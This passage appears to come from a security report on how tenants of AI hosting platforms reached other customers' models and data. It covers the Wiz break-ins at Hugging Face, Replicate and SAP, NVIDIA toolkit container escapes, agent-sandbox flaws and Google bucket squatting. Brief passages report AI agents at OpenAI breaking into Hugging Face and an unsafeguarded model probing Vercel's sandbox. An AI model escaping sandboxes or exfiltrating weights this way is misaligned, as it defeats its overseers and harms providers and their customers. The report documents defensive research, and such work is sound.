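The researchers first put their code in the part of the Dockerfile that runs when the app starts. The app's environment was tightly restricted, and they found no way out of it. They then moved the code to the part that runs while Hugging Face builds the image. The build ran in a different environment, which was connected to an internal container registry where finished images are stored.

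The registry also held other customers' images and did not restrict each build to its own customer's images, so the researchers could download or overwrite any image in it. An attacker could have replaced another customer's app with an altered copy, which Hugging Face would then have run. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

Hugging Face had isolated the running apps well but the builds badly. A build system runs the customer's instructions, just as the finished app does, and it needs permission to write to wherever the results are stored. It is easy to overlook because it runs for only a few minutes and no visitor connects to it.

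Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all issues related to the attack, but it did not say how much customer data had been exposed. By then it had bought Wiz's products for finding vulnerabilities and checking cloud settings, so neither company was a neutral judge of the other.

Hugging Face continued to accept pickle files, but it warned users about dangerous ones, promoted Safetensors, and separated the areas where models run more strictly from the rest of its systems. Only the stricter separation protects one tenant from another. Warnings help people who download a stranger's model, but an attacker who uploads a malicious model to break into the platform will ignore them. Hugging Face did not rule out dropping pickle later. A ban would have closed the attack route through the Inference API, but not the one through Spaces, which is designed to run customers' code.

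### Replicate: one queue for many customers

Replicate runs models for customers who do not want to manage accelerators themselves. A customer packages a model into a container image with Replicate's tool, Cog, and uploads the image. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers packaged their own code this way and gained root access inside their container.

The container had no special privileges on its node, so the researchers could not easily escape it. It also had no identity on the Kubernetes cluster, so they could not send commands to the control plane as they had at Hugging Face.

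The weak point was a second container in the same pod, which ran a program Replicate called "director". Director collected jobs from the rest of the platform and passed them to the model, so the untrusted model did not need access to Replicate's internal systems. The two containers could not see each other's processes, but containers in one pod normally share a network connection. The researchers' container also had permission to inspect and create raw network traffic, so they could read any unencrypted data director sent or received.

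The researchers found an unencrypted connection to Redis, a program that keeps data in memory for quick access. Redis required a password they did not have, but director had already logged in. They could insert commands into its open connection, and Redis would run them as if director had sent them.

Replicate used this Redis server as a queue to hold customers' requests until a machine running the right model could take them. Each entry contained the prompt, the model it was meant for, some information about the user, and an address to notify about the result. Because many customers' requests passed through the same queue, anyone who could send commands to the server could read and alter them all, even if the private models ran in perfectly isolated containers.

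To prove this without accessing another customer's data, the researchers used a second account of their own. They took one of its requests out of the queue, changed the notification address to a server they controlled, and put the request back. Their server received the prompt and then the model's output, which they were also able to change.

Wiz adds that an attacker could have queried other customers' private models, which is weaker access than copying the weights. With enough of a model's answers, an attacker can train an imitation, but this takes time and the imitation may be worse. Wiz did not demonstrate a way to download the weights.

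Replicate explained its mistake in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by staff members using the online handles nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. The company had known that it needed to encrypt director's traffic, but believed that the containers' network isolation gave it time to do so. It had missed that director and the model shared a network.

Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate first started encrypting its internal traffic. Wiz then suggested a smaller fix, removing the containers' raw network access, which Replicate made within a day, on 2 February. By 20 February, Replicate had also encrypted all internal traffic from the pods that run models. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anyone else had known of or exploited the flaw. The Hacker News (2024) reported the case in May, when the details became public.

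Replicate kept the shared queue, and Wiz later reached it again. Slides for a 2025 talk by two Wiz researchers, Ben-Sasson and Riancho, describe an escape from a Replicate container to the underlying node through a flaw in NVIDIA's container software. On the node, they found the password to the central Redis server. Encryption and the loss of raw network access didn't stop them because they no longer needed to use director's connection. They could again read and interfere with prompts and results for public and private models. The first repair had blocked one route to the queue without limiting what an attacker could do after reaching it. Replicate has since joined Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

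### SAP AI Core: a training job that took over the cluster

SAP, the German business software company, offers a service called AI Core for training and running AI models. Customers give AI Core the keys to their accounts on other services, such as AWS storage or SAP's own HANA database, so that it can reach their training data. A break-in to AI Core could therefore expose those accounts too.

Wiz's *SAPwned* begins with an ordinary customer account and training job. SAP let the customer describe the job in a file and then started a pod to run it, so running code in that pod was a normal use of the service.

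SAP had restricted the pod's network access with Istio, which controls traffic between pods through a small proxy placed next to each one. A Kubernetes admission controller, which accepts or rejects requested settings, blocked the dangerous options the researchers tried first, such as running as root, but allowed two others. One made the proxy's processes visible to the job, and from these the researchers took a token for reading Istio's central configuration. The other let the job run under any user ID except root's, including the one reserved for the proxy.

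Istio does not filter its own proxy's traffic, since the proxy must reach the network. The job ran as the proxy's user, so its traffic was not filtered either. As with the firewall rules in ChaosDB, the filter ran in the same environment as the tenant's code, which could therefore bypass it.

On the internal network, the researchers found services that trusted anyone who could connect:

| Internal service | What it did for SAP | What the researchers obtained |
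|---|---|---|
| Loki | Collected logs | AWS keys to a bucket of logs, including logs from customers' pods |
| Six shared file systems | Stored customers' files | Code and training data, in folders sorted by customer number |
| Tiller | Installed software on the cluster | Keys to SAP's internal stores of images and software, then administrator rights over the cluster |

Tiller, a component of an old version of Helm, was the most serious weakness. Helm is a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, and Tiller required no login by default. The researchers used Tiller to install their own package, which started a pod with full administrator rights. They could then have opened other customers' pods to copy models, datasets and code, or tampered with running models.

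Administrator rights also exposed the keys that customers had stored in the service. The researchers had stored keys for AWS, HANA and Docker Hub, a public store for container images, in their own account, and they could read all of them in plain text. They also found one of SAP's own keys, which could be used to read and overwrite SAP's images on Google's registry. An attacker with the same access could have used a customer's AWS key to reach the data in that customer's AWS account, however well the customer had secured it.

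Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024. On 16 February SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant secrets. Twelve days later, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix with two new vulnerabilities. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, and Wiz published its findings in July, saying that no customer data had been compromised. A fix is likely to be bypassed in this way when one outer barrier protects many services that require no login, because each new hole in the barrier exposes the same services. Wiz thought that securing the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

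### What the attacks could do to private models

| Platform and part | What the tenant could run | Which barrier was missing | Could an attacker read private models? | Could an attacker change them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, shared inference | A model file that ran code on loading | A block between the pod and its node's credentials | Wiz says so, but its detailed account ends at cluster secrets | Not shown |
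| Hugging Face, app builds | Instructions for building an app | Separate permissions for each customer's images | Only models packed inside an app's image | Yes, by overwriting such an image |
| Replicate | A packaged model with its own code | A separate network for the trusted component, and encryption | Could query them, but Wiz showed no way to copy weights | Could change prompts and answers, but not shown for weights |
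| SAP AI Core | An ordinary training job | Logins on internal services | Yes | Yes |

SAP AI Core is the clearest case of exposed models, since the researchers gained administrator access to its Kubernetes cluster, and an administrator can open anything that runs there. Changing a model can be as serious as stealing it. If an attacker altered a model that approves invoices so that it accepted a few it should reject, the company using it might not notice for months.

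The researchers used credentials and internal services that were already reachable over the network, so they did not need to defeat a hypervisor or discover a new flaw in the Linux kernel. Most of the fixes were well known: requiring a login, encrypting traffic, and giving each customer separate permissions. The platforms may have left this work undone because they had grown fast. Replicate's account supports that explanation, since its staff knew about the missing encryption and had put off adding it.

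The three break-ins show that well-known companies with many paying customers had these flaws in production at the same time. They do not show how common such flaws were. Wiz said it had reviewed several leading AI services, but it published accounts of the ones it broke into and would have had little reason to write about a platform that withstood an attempt.

### The same weaknesses in 2025

Smithery also gave its build system too many privileges. It hosts MCP servers, small programs that connect AI applications to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol standard. Smithery built customers' code into containers. A settings file specified which folder to build from, but Smithery did not check that the folder belonged to the customer's code.

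In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian pointed this setting at a folder outside its own code, and the build copied in private files from Smithery's build machine. These included a token for Fly.io, the cloud where Smithery ran its customers' programs. The build machine needed the token only to store finished images, but it also allowed its holder to run commands on the Fly.io machines. Smithery's Fly.io account contained 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers.

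Smithery hosted tools rather than model weights. Fly.io separated these programs with hardware virtualisation, but this did not protect them, because the token gave control of every machine from outside. GitGuardian recorded the incoming traffic on one hosted server and captured a key that a client had sent with its request. Thousands of customers may have had keys exposed in this way. Smithery replaced the token within a day of the report and completed the repair a day later. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

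At Paperspace, a platform owned by the cloud company DigitalOcean, customers shared a cluster. Ben-Sasson and Riancho escaped from their container using the same NVIDIA flaw as at Replicate. The node held powerful Kubernetes credentials that let them list more than 700 nodes and read secrets. They demonstrated this on their own container. According to their slides, an attacker could have reached customers' models, source code and secrets. At both Paperspace and Hugging Face, one tenant's machine held credentials that were useful against other tenants, though at Hugging Face the researchers had obtained a node's identity without escaping the container.

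Large clouds can have these flaws too. Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models And Run Malicious Code* describes a broadly valid Google token in a container that served customers' models.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise providers not to rely on containers as the only barrier, and recommend virtual machines or gVisor, software that puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel. These measures would have made the escapes at Replicate and Paperspace harder, but would have done little about Smithery's token or SAP's unprotected services, which an attacker could use without escaping a container.

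### Agent sandboxes in 2026

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, often write code and need somewhere to run it, so several companies rent out sandboxes to run it in. Nobody reviews the code first, and text in a web page or document the agent read may have caused it to write something harmful. A sandbox provider must therefore assume that some of its tenants' code is hostile, even when the tenants themselves are honest.

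E2B, one of these providers, uses the 2026 Linux flaw Copy Fail to argue against separating tenants with containers. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and all containers on a machine share those copies. Copy Fail let a program in one container alter them and so affect every other tenant on the same host. E2B gives each sandbox its own virtual machine and kernel, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument. But AWS and Google reached the same view of containers for their own services.

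Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, also uses a separate virtual machine for each sandbox. The company assumes that the tenant's code is hostile and has full control of the kernel inside that virtual machine (Vercel, 2026). Its network firewall runs on the host, where the tenant's code cannot change it or switch it off. Wiz had recommended this placement after ChaosDB, and it would have prevented the first step of the attack on SAP.

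The firewall matters because hostile code may have no reason to attack the virtual machine. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that code with unrestricted network access can send out whatever it can read, or search the provider's internal network for more valuable targets. Wiz's 2024 attacks worked largely this way.

In August 2026 Vercel invited researchers to break its sandbox, offering $1 million in total rewards and up to $50,000 for a flaw that exposed another tenant's data. The challenge came weeks after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Before the challenge began, Vercel's technology chief had an AI model without safeguards try to escape the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the virtual machine's kernel and built a copy of the system to run tests on.

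The challenge produced one finding that Vercel rated critical. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo says his team at the security company pwn.ai found the underlying flaw within three days. The flaw was in the Linux kernel's networking code and let a virtual machine read small pieces of the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that this worked in Vercel's live sandboxes, but that the researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. Reading host memory is serious even without running code on the host, because the memory of a host that serves several tenants may contain their data or the host's own credentials.

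PwnEscape differs from the pattern of 2024. Yibelo saw no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox and considered it better protected than the industry norm. The team needed a previously unknown flaw in widely shared software, whereas Wiz had needed only an open internal service. This is real progress in design, but a single flaw in shared software can affect many providers at once, and Vercel notified others whose systems were vulnerable.

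Researchers at the security startup AIR found a different weakness in the same product. Customers can restrict a Vercel sandbox to a list of approved servers. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, which caused that server to contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The firewall detected only the permitted connection. When AIR published its findings on 12 October, Vercel had no patch and told the researchers it needed time to develop one. AIR had found no sign of an attack but could not rule one out, since the flaw appeared to be old.

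Any leaked data would have belonged to the customer whose agent was running in the sandbox. The agent did not gain access to other customers' data, so this was not a cross-tenant flaw. For a model developer, however, such a leak could be the first step in a theft of model weights, because a few lines of text can contain the key to a storage bucket that may hold terabytes of them. Vercel's firewall offers a partial remedy. It can add login details to outgoing requests, so code in the sandbox can use a service without holding the key to it.

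## Escapes through NVIDIA's container software

Ben-Sasson and Riancho escaped their containers at Replicate and Paperspace through a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, open-source software that gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. Many other companies that run AI models in containers also rely on the toolkit.

After breaking into AI hosting platforms, Wiz's researchers wanted to know whether customers who shared a GPU could read each other's models through the chip. While looking at NVIDIA's supporting software, they noticed how much work the NVIDIA Container Toolkit did on the host for each container, and they set the chip research aside to study the toolkit.

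### What the toolkit does before a container starts

A container normally has no access to its host's GPUs. To use one, a program in the container needs the device itself and NVIDIA's driver libraries, the files through which programs use the driver. These libraries must be compatible with the host's driver. Whoever built the container image may not know which driver the host runs, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the libraries when the container starts.

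Wiz describes the sequence for Docker, a common program for running containers. Docker turns the user's request into a description of the container and normally passes it to runc, a lower-level program that creates the container. The toolkit intercepts the description and adds a task called a hook. The hook mounts the devices and libraries, making them appear inside the container's file system. Runc sets up the container's separate view of files and processes, runs the hook, applies the remaining restrictions and starts the customer's program.

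The hook needs high privilege because a container must not be able to mount parts of the host itself. If it could add a GPU this way, it could also add the host's disk. The hook also has to finish before the customer's program starts, since that program needs the GPU to be present. At that point, some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force, but its file system already holds whatever the customer put in the image. The hook therefore has power over the whole host while it works on files the customer supplied.

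On Kubernetes, NVIDIA's GPU Operator automatically installs the toolkit on the cluster's GPU nodes. Many ready-made virtual machine images also include the toolkit, so a company may have it without choosing to install it.

### CVE-2024-0132: a path that changed after the check

The vulnerability CVE-2024-0132 came from a compatibility feature. A container may use a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, than the host's driver supports, so NVIDIA supplies compatibility libraries that an image can include. The toolkit looked for these libraries in the image and mounted them in the folder where programs would find them.

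Both locations were supposed to be inside the container. The toolkit first followed any links in each library's path and checked that the result was inside the container. It then mounted the libraries one at a time without repeating the check, even though each mount changed the file system. An attacker could build an image in which one mount replaced the next library with a link leading out of the container. The toolkit would then follow the link and mount the host's entire file system inside the attacker's container.

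This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. NVIDIA's developers assumed that a path would still lead to the same file a moment after the toolkit checked it.

At first, the attacker could only read the host's files, because the toolkit mounted them read-only. But the software that manages containers receives commands through a socket, a connection point that appears as a file, and Linux lets programs send data to a socket even on a read-only mount. Wiz's researchers used this socket to start a second container with full rights over the host.

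The flaw also affected gVisor, the extra layer that Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend, because the toolkit created the opening from the host's side. The final takeover through the socket needed adjustments on some versions of Linux.

Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. Wiz withheld the technical details to give providers time to install the fix, and extended the delay when NVIDIA's security team found that the fix did not fully work.

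### CVE-2025-23359: the incomplete repair

The September fix left the compatibility feature in place, and attackers could still exploit the gap between check and use. NVIDIA published this second flaw as CVE-2025-23359 in February 2025. In *CVE-2025-23359*, Yupeng (2025) of Huawei also reported a way around the first fix, and Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes the same failure. Since several teams found the flaw, a capable attacker who studied the first fix could probably have found it too. Providers that installed the September update immediately remained exposed for more than four months.

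NVIDIA first tried to make it safe for the toolkit to mount an image's compatibility libraries in the usual library folder. Its second repair turned this operation off by default, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue.

Some applications depended on the old behaviour, so NVIDIA included a setting that restores it and warned that using it removes the protection. A provider whose customers complain about broken applications has a reason to turn the setting on. Its other tenants can't see whether the setting is on, and checking the toolkit's version number wouldn't tell them.

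### NVIDIAScape: a helper that took settings from the image

In May 2025, Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz demonstrated another escape at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest that passes its entries on to the manufacturers. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that they earned $30,000 for it. The flaw is CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz calls NVIDIAScape.

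It involved the same compatibility feature. A small helper program sets up the feature while the container is being created, and runs with high privilege on the host. The helper receives environment variables, which are named settings passed on by whatever started it. An image can legitimately define such variables for the customer's own program. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit's older hooks started with a clean set of variables, but that this newer type of hook also received the image's variables by default, and NVIDIA had not changed that default.

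A standard Linux setting makes a program load extra code when it starts. An attacker could put that setting and the code in an image, and the helper would load the code and run it as root on the host. Wiz needed only a three-line image definition to do this. The developers had assumed that a host program would get its settings from the host.

The fix was also small. In *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, kidbomb compared the toolkit before and after the fix and found that NVIDIA now gives the helper its own explicit list of settings, which keeps out settings from the image.

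NVIDIA gave the flaw a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* accepts the score but rates the flaw one step lower, as "Important", because an attacker must already be able to run something in a container on the machine. The lower rating makes sense for a company that runs only its own software, but on an AI hosting platform that accepts customers' container images, anyone who can open an account meets that requirement.

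Red Hat's AI product used the toolkit but was not vulnerable, because it used a recent version with the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to container software. CDI had also protected its users from the two earlier flaws, but it did not protect against every flaw. NVIDIA's bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces, lists toolkit versions before 1.17.5 as vulnerable to NVIDIAScape only when they used CDI.

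The same bulletin covers a fourth flaw, CVE-2025-23267. Two researchers at Huawei Cloud found it in another of the toolkit's hooks. A specially made image could cause that hook to follow a link to an unintended location. NVIDIA gave the flaw a severity score of 8.5 for tampering and disruption, with no loss of confidential data.

The three escapes affected these versions:

| Flaw | Fix published | Severity | Toolkit versions | GPU Operator versions | Assumption that failed |
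|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1; fixed in 1.16.2 | Up to 24.6.1; fixed in 24.6.2 | A checked path still leads to the same file when the toolkit uses it |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3; fixed in 1.17.4 | Up to 24.9.1; fixed in 24.9.2 | The first repair had closed the gap |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7; fixed in 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0; fixed in 25.3.1 | A helper on the host gets its settings only from the host |

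### What an attacker holds on the host

All three flaws could give an attacker root on the host, and with it the files of every container there. With root, the attacker can also read the memory of running programs and watch the host's network traffic. If a neighbouring container is serving a model, the attacker can copy the weights from its disk or from memory while they load. Encrypting the stored weights does not help much, because the running model needs them decrypted. The attacker can also change the neighbour's model or its answers.

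A frontier model may not share servers with other customers, because it is large enough to use every GPU in many servers. An attacker who escapes from a small rented container would then probably be on a different server from the model, one shared with other small customers.

To get from there to the frontier model, the attacker would need credentials that work beyond that one machine. Hosts often have them, as the nodes at Paperspace and Replicate did. Wiz says that at some providers CVE-2024-0132 allowed an attacker to fully compromise a Kubernetes cluster shared by many tenants. For a developer with very large models, what a node's credentials can access may therefore matter more than which other tenants share the node.

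### When each container has its own virtual machine

Suppose one provider runs containers for ten customers on a single operating system. A second provider gives each customer a virtual machine with its own GPU, and the toolkit runs inside that virtual machine. An attacker rents space from both and uploads the same malicious image.

At the first provider, the escape gives the attacker root on a machine shared with nine other customers. At the second, it gives the attacker root only on their own virtual machine, which contains nothing belonging to anyone else. To reach another tenant there, the attacker must also break the hypervisor, which is harder but possible, as PwnEscape showed in October 2026.

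Virtual machines help only if they separate the hosting platform's own customers from one another. A platform that rents one virtual machine from a large cloud can run many customers' containers inside it. Edera's *A Critical NVIDIA AI Vulnerability and The Principle of Isolation* says that AI providers often work this way because separate machines cost more. Edera sells isolation software, so it has an interest in making this claim, but Wiz also found that AI providers tended to run different customers' models as containers on shared machines.

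Separate virtual machines also lose much of their value if the provider leaves powerful credentials within a tenant's reach, as in ChaosDB.

### The 37% figure

When NVIDIAScape became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported that it "affects 37% of cloud environments" and, in the same sentence, described how an attacker could steal the models of all other customers on the same hardware. A reader could easily conclude that one tenant could steal another's models in more than a third of cloud environments.

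SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* says that Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% could be vulnerable. An environment here is presumably one organisation's collection of cloud accounts, and it would count as vulnerable if even one machine had an old version of the toolkit.

Almost every installed copy of the software is still vulnerable on the day a fix comes out, so the 37% is probably close to the share of organisations that had the toolkit at all. This reading is supported by Wiz's figure from ten months earlier of over 35% of cloud environments for CVE-2024-0132, a different flaw in the same software.

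Most organisations that have the toolkit are not hosting platforms. A hospital, for example, might run its own model for reading X-rays in a virtual machine on Azure. If an employee downloads a poisoned container image, NVIDIAScape lets the attacker escape from the container into the hospital's virtual machine. That is a serious problem for the hospital, but the attacker has not reached another Azure customer's account.

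Some of the counted machines may not have been exploitable, for example if the toolkit came with the machine's image and never ran a container. Configuration also matters, since the vulnerable helper ran only when the compatibility feature was in a particular mode, according to kidbomb.

One tenant can reach another only if the provider runs strangers' images, puts several customers' containers on one operating system, and has a vulnerable version of the toolkit in a vulnerable configuration. The 37% figure doesn't measure how many environments meet the first two conditions. The share that meets all three must be far smaller, but a percentage of environments is a poor measure of the harm. If five of 1,000 environments belonged to vulnerable hosting platforms with 10,000 customers each, only 0.5% of the environments would have a cross-tenant flaw, but 50,000 customers would depend on them.

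### One component in many providers

The break-ins to Cosmos DB and SAP AI Core each depended on one company's mistakes in one service, so customers of competitors were safe from them. The flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit affected competing providers at the same time because they had all installed it. A developer who moves weights to another GPU cloud after a bad security review may still be relying on the same flawed software, and a provider's clean record is little comfort if nobody had yet discovered the flaw.

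One advantage of shared software is that a single fix can protect every provider that installs it, including small ones that could never have found the flaw themselves. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026) lists an update from the Linux company SUSE that covers CVE-2024-0132, dated 16 February 2026, almost 17 months after NVIDIA's first fix. Other SUSE users may have received the fix sooner, but the date shows how long old versions can remain in the software that providers install. A field test of GPU clouds in 2026 found some providers still vulnerable.

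### Toolkit and driver flaws in 2026

NVIDIA disclosed another toolkit flaw, CVE-2026-24260, on 1 July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes it as another gap between check and use and gives its severity as 8.5. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1, and could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed toolkit version. As of 13 November, OffSeq, a security company that tracks such flaws, knew of no reports that anyone had exploited it.

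This type of flaw returned after nearly two years, which suggests that the toolkit's basic design makes it hard to avoid. As long as a privileged program on the host has to work with files from a customer's image, each new feature is another chance for that program to rely on a file for slightly longer than is safe.

Besides the toolkit, tenants' containers on the same machine share NVIDIA's GPU driver, which runs with the host's privileges. On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced that an attacker had exploited flaws in the driver to break into containers at its Gwangju data centre. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that NHN Cloud later found malicious code on some of its hypervisors, and that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses. NHN Cloud had not confirmed any theft of personal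 data.

NHN Cloud has not identified the driver flaws. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had published five serious driver flaws on 30 September, two months before the first recorded intrusion attempt, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attacker used any of them. NHN Cloud may have been late to install a fix, or, if the attacker used other flaws, there may have been no fix to install.

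It is also unclear how the attacker got from a container to the hypervisors. The attacker may have used only the driver. But NHN Cloud also shut off access to a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked, so the attacker may also have used stolen credentials, as Wiz did in its break-ins.

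## Flaws in names and identities that cross accounts

A tenant can also reach another tenant's data without escaping from any machine if the provider's software confuses two customers when checking who owns a resource or who is requesting it. Most recent examples come from Google's cloud, including several from Vertex AI, its platform for training and serving models. This may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

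### One list of names for every customer

All Google Cloud customers take their storage bucket names from a single global namespace. If a hospital has a bucket called "scans-2026", nobody else can create one with that name. Google also warns that bucket names are publicly visible. Amazon's storage service has had a global namespace since 2006, according to AWS. Each bucket belongs to one account, but the first account to claim a free name gets it.

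Bucket squatting takes advantage of this. The attacker guesses a bucket name that the victim's software will use later and creates that bucket first, in the attacker's account. The victim's software then finds a bucket with the right name and puts its data there.

Focal Security, which sells cloud security reviews, found this weakness in three Google products. *Kicking the Bucket*, by Focal researcher Amiad, lists three conditions for an attack. The attacker must be able to predict the bucket's name, the victim must not have created the bucket yet, and the victim's software must use the bucket without an ownership check or other safeguard.

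The cloud's permission system allows the upload because it checks whether the bucket's owner has granted access, and the owner is the attacker, who has opened the bucket to everyone. The victim's software treats the bucket's existence as proof that the victim owns it.

### VertexSquat: a harmful file in the victim's own experiment

Vertex AI's Experiments feature records training runs so that engineers can compare how different settings affect a model. Engineers use it through a Python library that Google publishes and customers install on their own machines. By default, the library stored experiments in a bucket whose name combined the customer's project ID, the words "vertex-staging" and the region. Project IDs are often easy to find, and the library did not check whether the bucket belonged to the customer.

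Suppose a laboratory moves some of its work to a region it has never used, because accelerators are available there. An attacker who knows the laboratory's project ID has already created a bucket with the default name for that region. When an engineer saves an experiment, the files go to the attacker's bucket, where the attacker can read them. They include pickle files, which can run code when loaded, so the attacker adds code to them. That code runs the next time the engineer opens the experiment, in a notebook or on a laptop. The attacker can then use the engineer's identity to reach anything the engineer can, possibly including the laboratory's finished model weights.

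Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-2473 in an entry dated 20 February 2026. According to the entry, the flaw could allow cross-tenant code execution, "model theft" and poisoning. The flaw affected versions of the library from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0.

The bulletin told customers they did not need to do anything. That is hard to reconcile with a flaw in software on customers' machines, and another entry from the same day, about a different flaw in the same library, told them to update. Google may also have changed something on its own side. If it did not, customers with an old copy of the library would have remained exposed.

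### The same bucket name again

On 5 March 2026, two weeks after that bulletin, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that newer versions of the library still had the problem elsewhere. As Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains, the library used the same predictable bucket name when a customer uploaded a model to Vertex AI without choosing a bucket. It checked whether the bucket existed, but not who owned it. Google had evidently fixed the problem for experiments but not for model uploads.

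The researchers used this to swap a model during its upload. After the file arrived in the attacker's bucket, Vertex AI took about 2.5 seconds to read it. A small program in the attacker's account detected the new file and replaced it within 1.4 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, Google's serving container loaded the replacement and ran its code, which sent the container's access token to the attacker.

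That token could also read the files of other models in the same tenant project. Google owns these projects and runs managed services in them, and customers cannot enter them directly. In the tenant project of its own test environment, Unit 42 found a complete model with its trained weights. An attacker could therefore have stolen models that the victim had uploaded safely before the attack.

An attacker who wanted only the newly uploaded weights would not have had to win the race, because the victim's software had already delivered them to a bucket that the attacker owned. The attacker could copy them at any time, and the upload looked normal to the victim.

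Google added a random ending to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. The random ending stops attackers from guessing the name, and the ownership check works even if they learn it. The Hacker News (2026) noted in June that the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so customers who watch only the catalogue may have missed it. The researchers had seen no sign of exploitation.

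The researchers used a language model to search the library's code for places where a customer's project details determined the name of a cloud resource. They say analysis that once took days is now much faster, and presumably it is faster for attackers too.

### GeminiSquat, MountSquat and the search for a lasting fix

GeminiSquat (CVE-2026-1727) affected Gemini Enterprise, a Google service that lets AI agents work with a company's internal data. The service used a bucket named after the customer's project number, the location and the type of data source when importing data. A squatter could read or change the imported data, and so influence the agents' answers. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), Google has protected all versions after 12 December 2025.

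MountSquat affected Cloud Run, which runs customers' containers. Customers can attach a folder that Cloud Run syncs with a bucket. If the customer did not choose a bucket, Cloud Run generated a bucket name from the project number, service name and region, all of which appear in the service's public web address. A squatter who claimed that name first could read and change every file in the folder while the customer's program was using it.

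Google fixed these flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, but another of the same kind appeared later. *Bucket Squatting in Vertex AI Search for Commerce*, which Lutra Security published on 26 August 2026, describes a flaw that let an attacker who knew a customer's project number read and alter data on its way into a shopping search service. Google had fixed it in April.

Google knew about this danger. In September 2025, two of its security managers, Amir and Mulugeta (2025), advised customers in *How to combat bucket squatting in five steps* to avoid predictable names, and called the attack difficult to spot but easy to carry out. Google also tells customers not to put project names or numbers in bucket names, but its own products were doing this. A large company cannot easily make every team follow such advice, and one forgotten function is enough to make the attack possible.

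AWS's own teams commonly made the same mistake, according to One Cloud Please's *Bucketsquatting is (Finally) Dead* (2026) by Ian Mckay, an engineer who has reported these flaws to AWS for about a decade. In March 2026 AWS introduced bucket names that contain the customer's account number and that only that account can create, so knowing the name no longer helps an attacker. But customers have to choose the new names, and buckets with old names remain unprotected until their owners move the data.

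A name can remain a risk after its owner stops using it. If a customer deletes a bucket, anyone can create a new one with the same name, and forgotten programs may still send data to it or fetch software from it. Amir and Mulugeta describe an experiment in which the security company watchTowr took over about 150 abandoned buckets and received more than eight million requests in two months, including some from military networks and banks.

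### A notebook with somebody else's login

Names are one way to confuse two customers. Another is to run one customer's program with another's identity.

Vertex AI Workbench provides notebooks on virtual machines in the customer's project. A notebook can be set to run as a single named person, with access to everything that person can open. Google then places the person's credentials in the machine's metadata service, an internal service like the one from which Wiz had taken credentials at Hugging Face. Google knew this was sensitive, so it blocked remote logins and custom scripts on these machines.

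Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes how the security company got around those limits. An attacker could create a notebook in their own project and name a stranger at another company as its user. When the machine was ready, Google's standard startup script sent a report, with the machine's credentials attached as proof of identity, to a web address that the attacker could change.

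The script had no credentials to send when the machine first started, because the victim had not yet used the notebook. The victim had to click one button, "Open JupyterLab", on a genuine Google page. If the victim had authorised Workbench to act on their behalf, this click placed their credentials on the machine. The attacker then started a software upgrade, which reran the startup script, and the script sent the victim's access token to the attacker's server.

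The victim did not have to type a password, install anything or visit a fake website. An employee trained to check the web address before logging in would have found nothing wrong. The attack still needed a specific person to open an unexpected notebook in a stranger's project, so it suited targeted theft better than a mass attack. At a model developer, the most useful victim would be an engineer with access to the weights, and any copying with the stolen token would probably have appeared in the logs as that engineer's own work.

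Tenable's *CVE-2026-2244* (2026) dates the exposure from 21 July 2025 to 30 January 2026. Tenable reported it on 23 November 2025. Google removed the script from new machines and stopped customers from changing the address.

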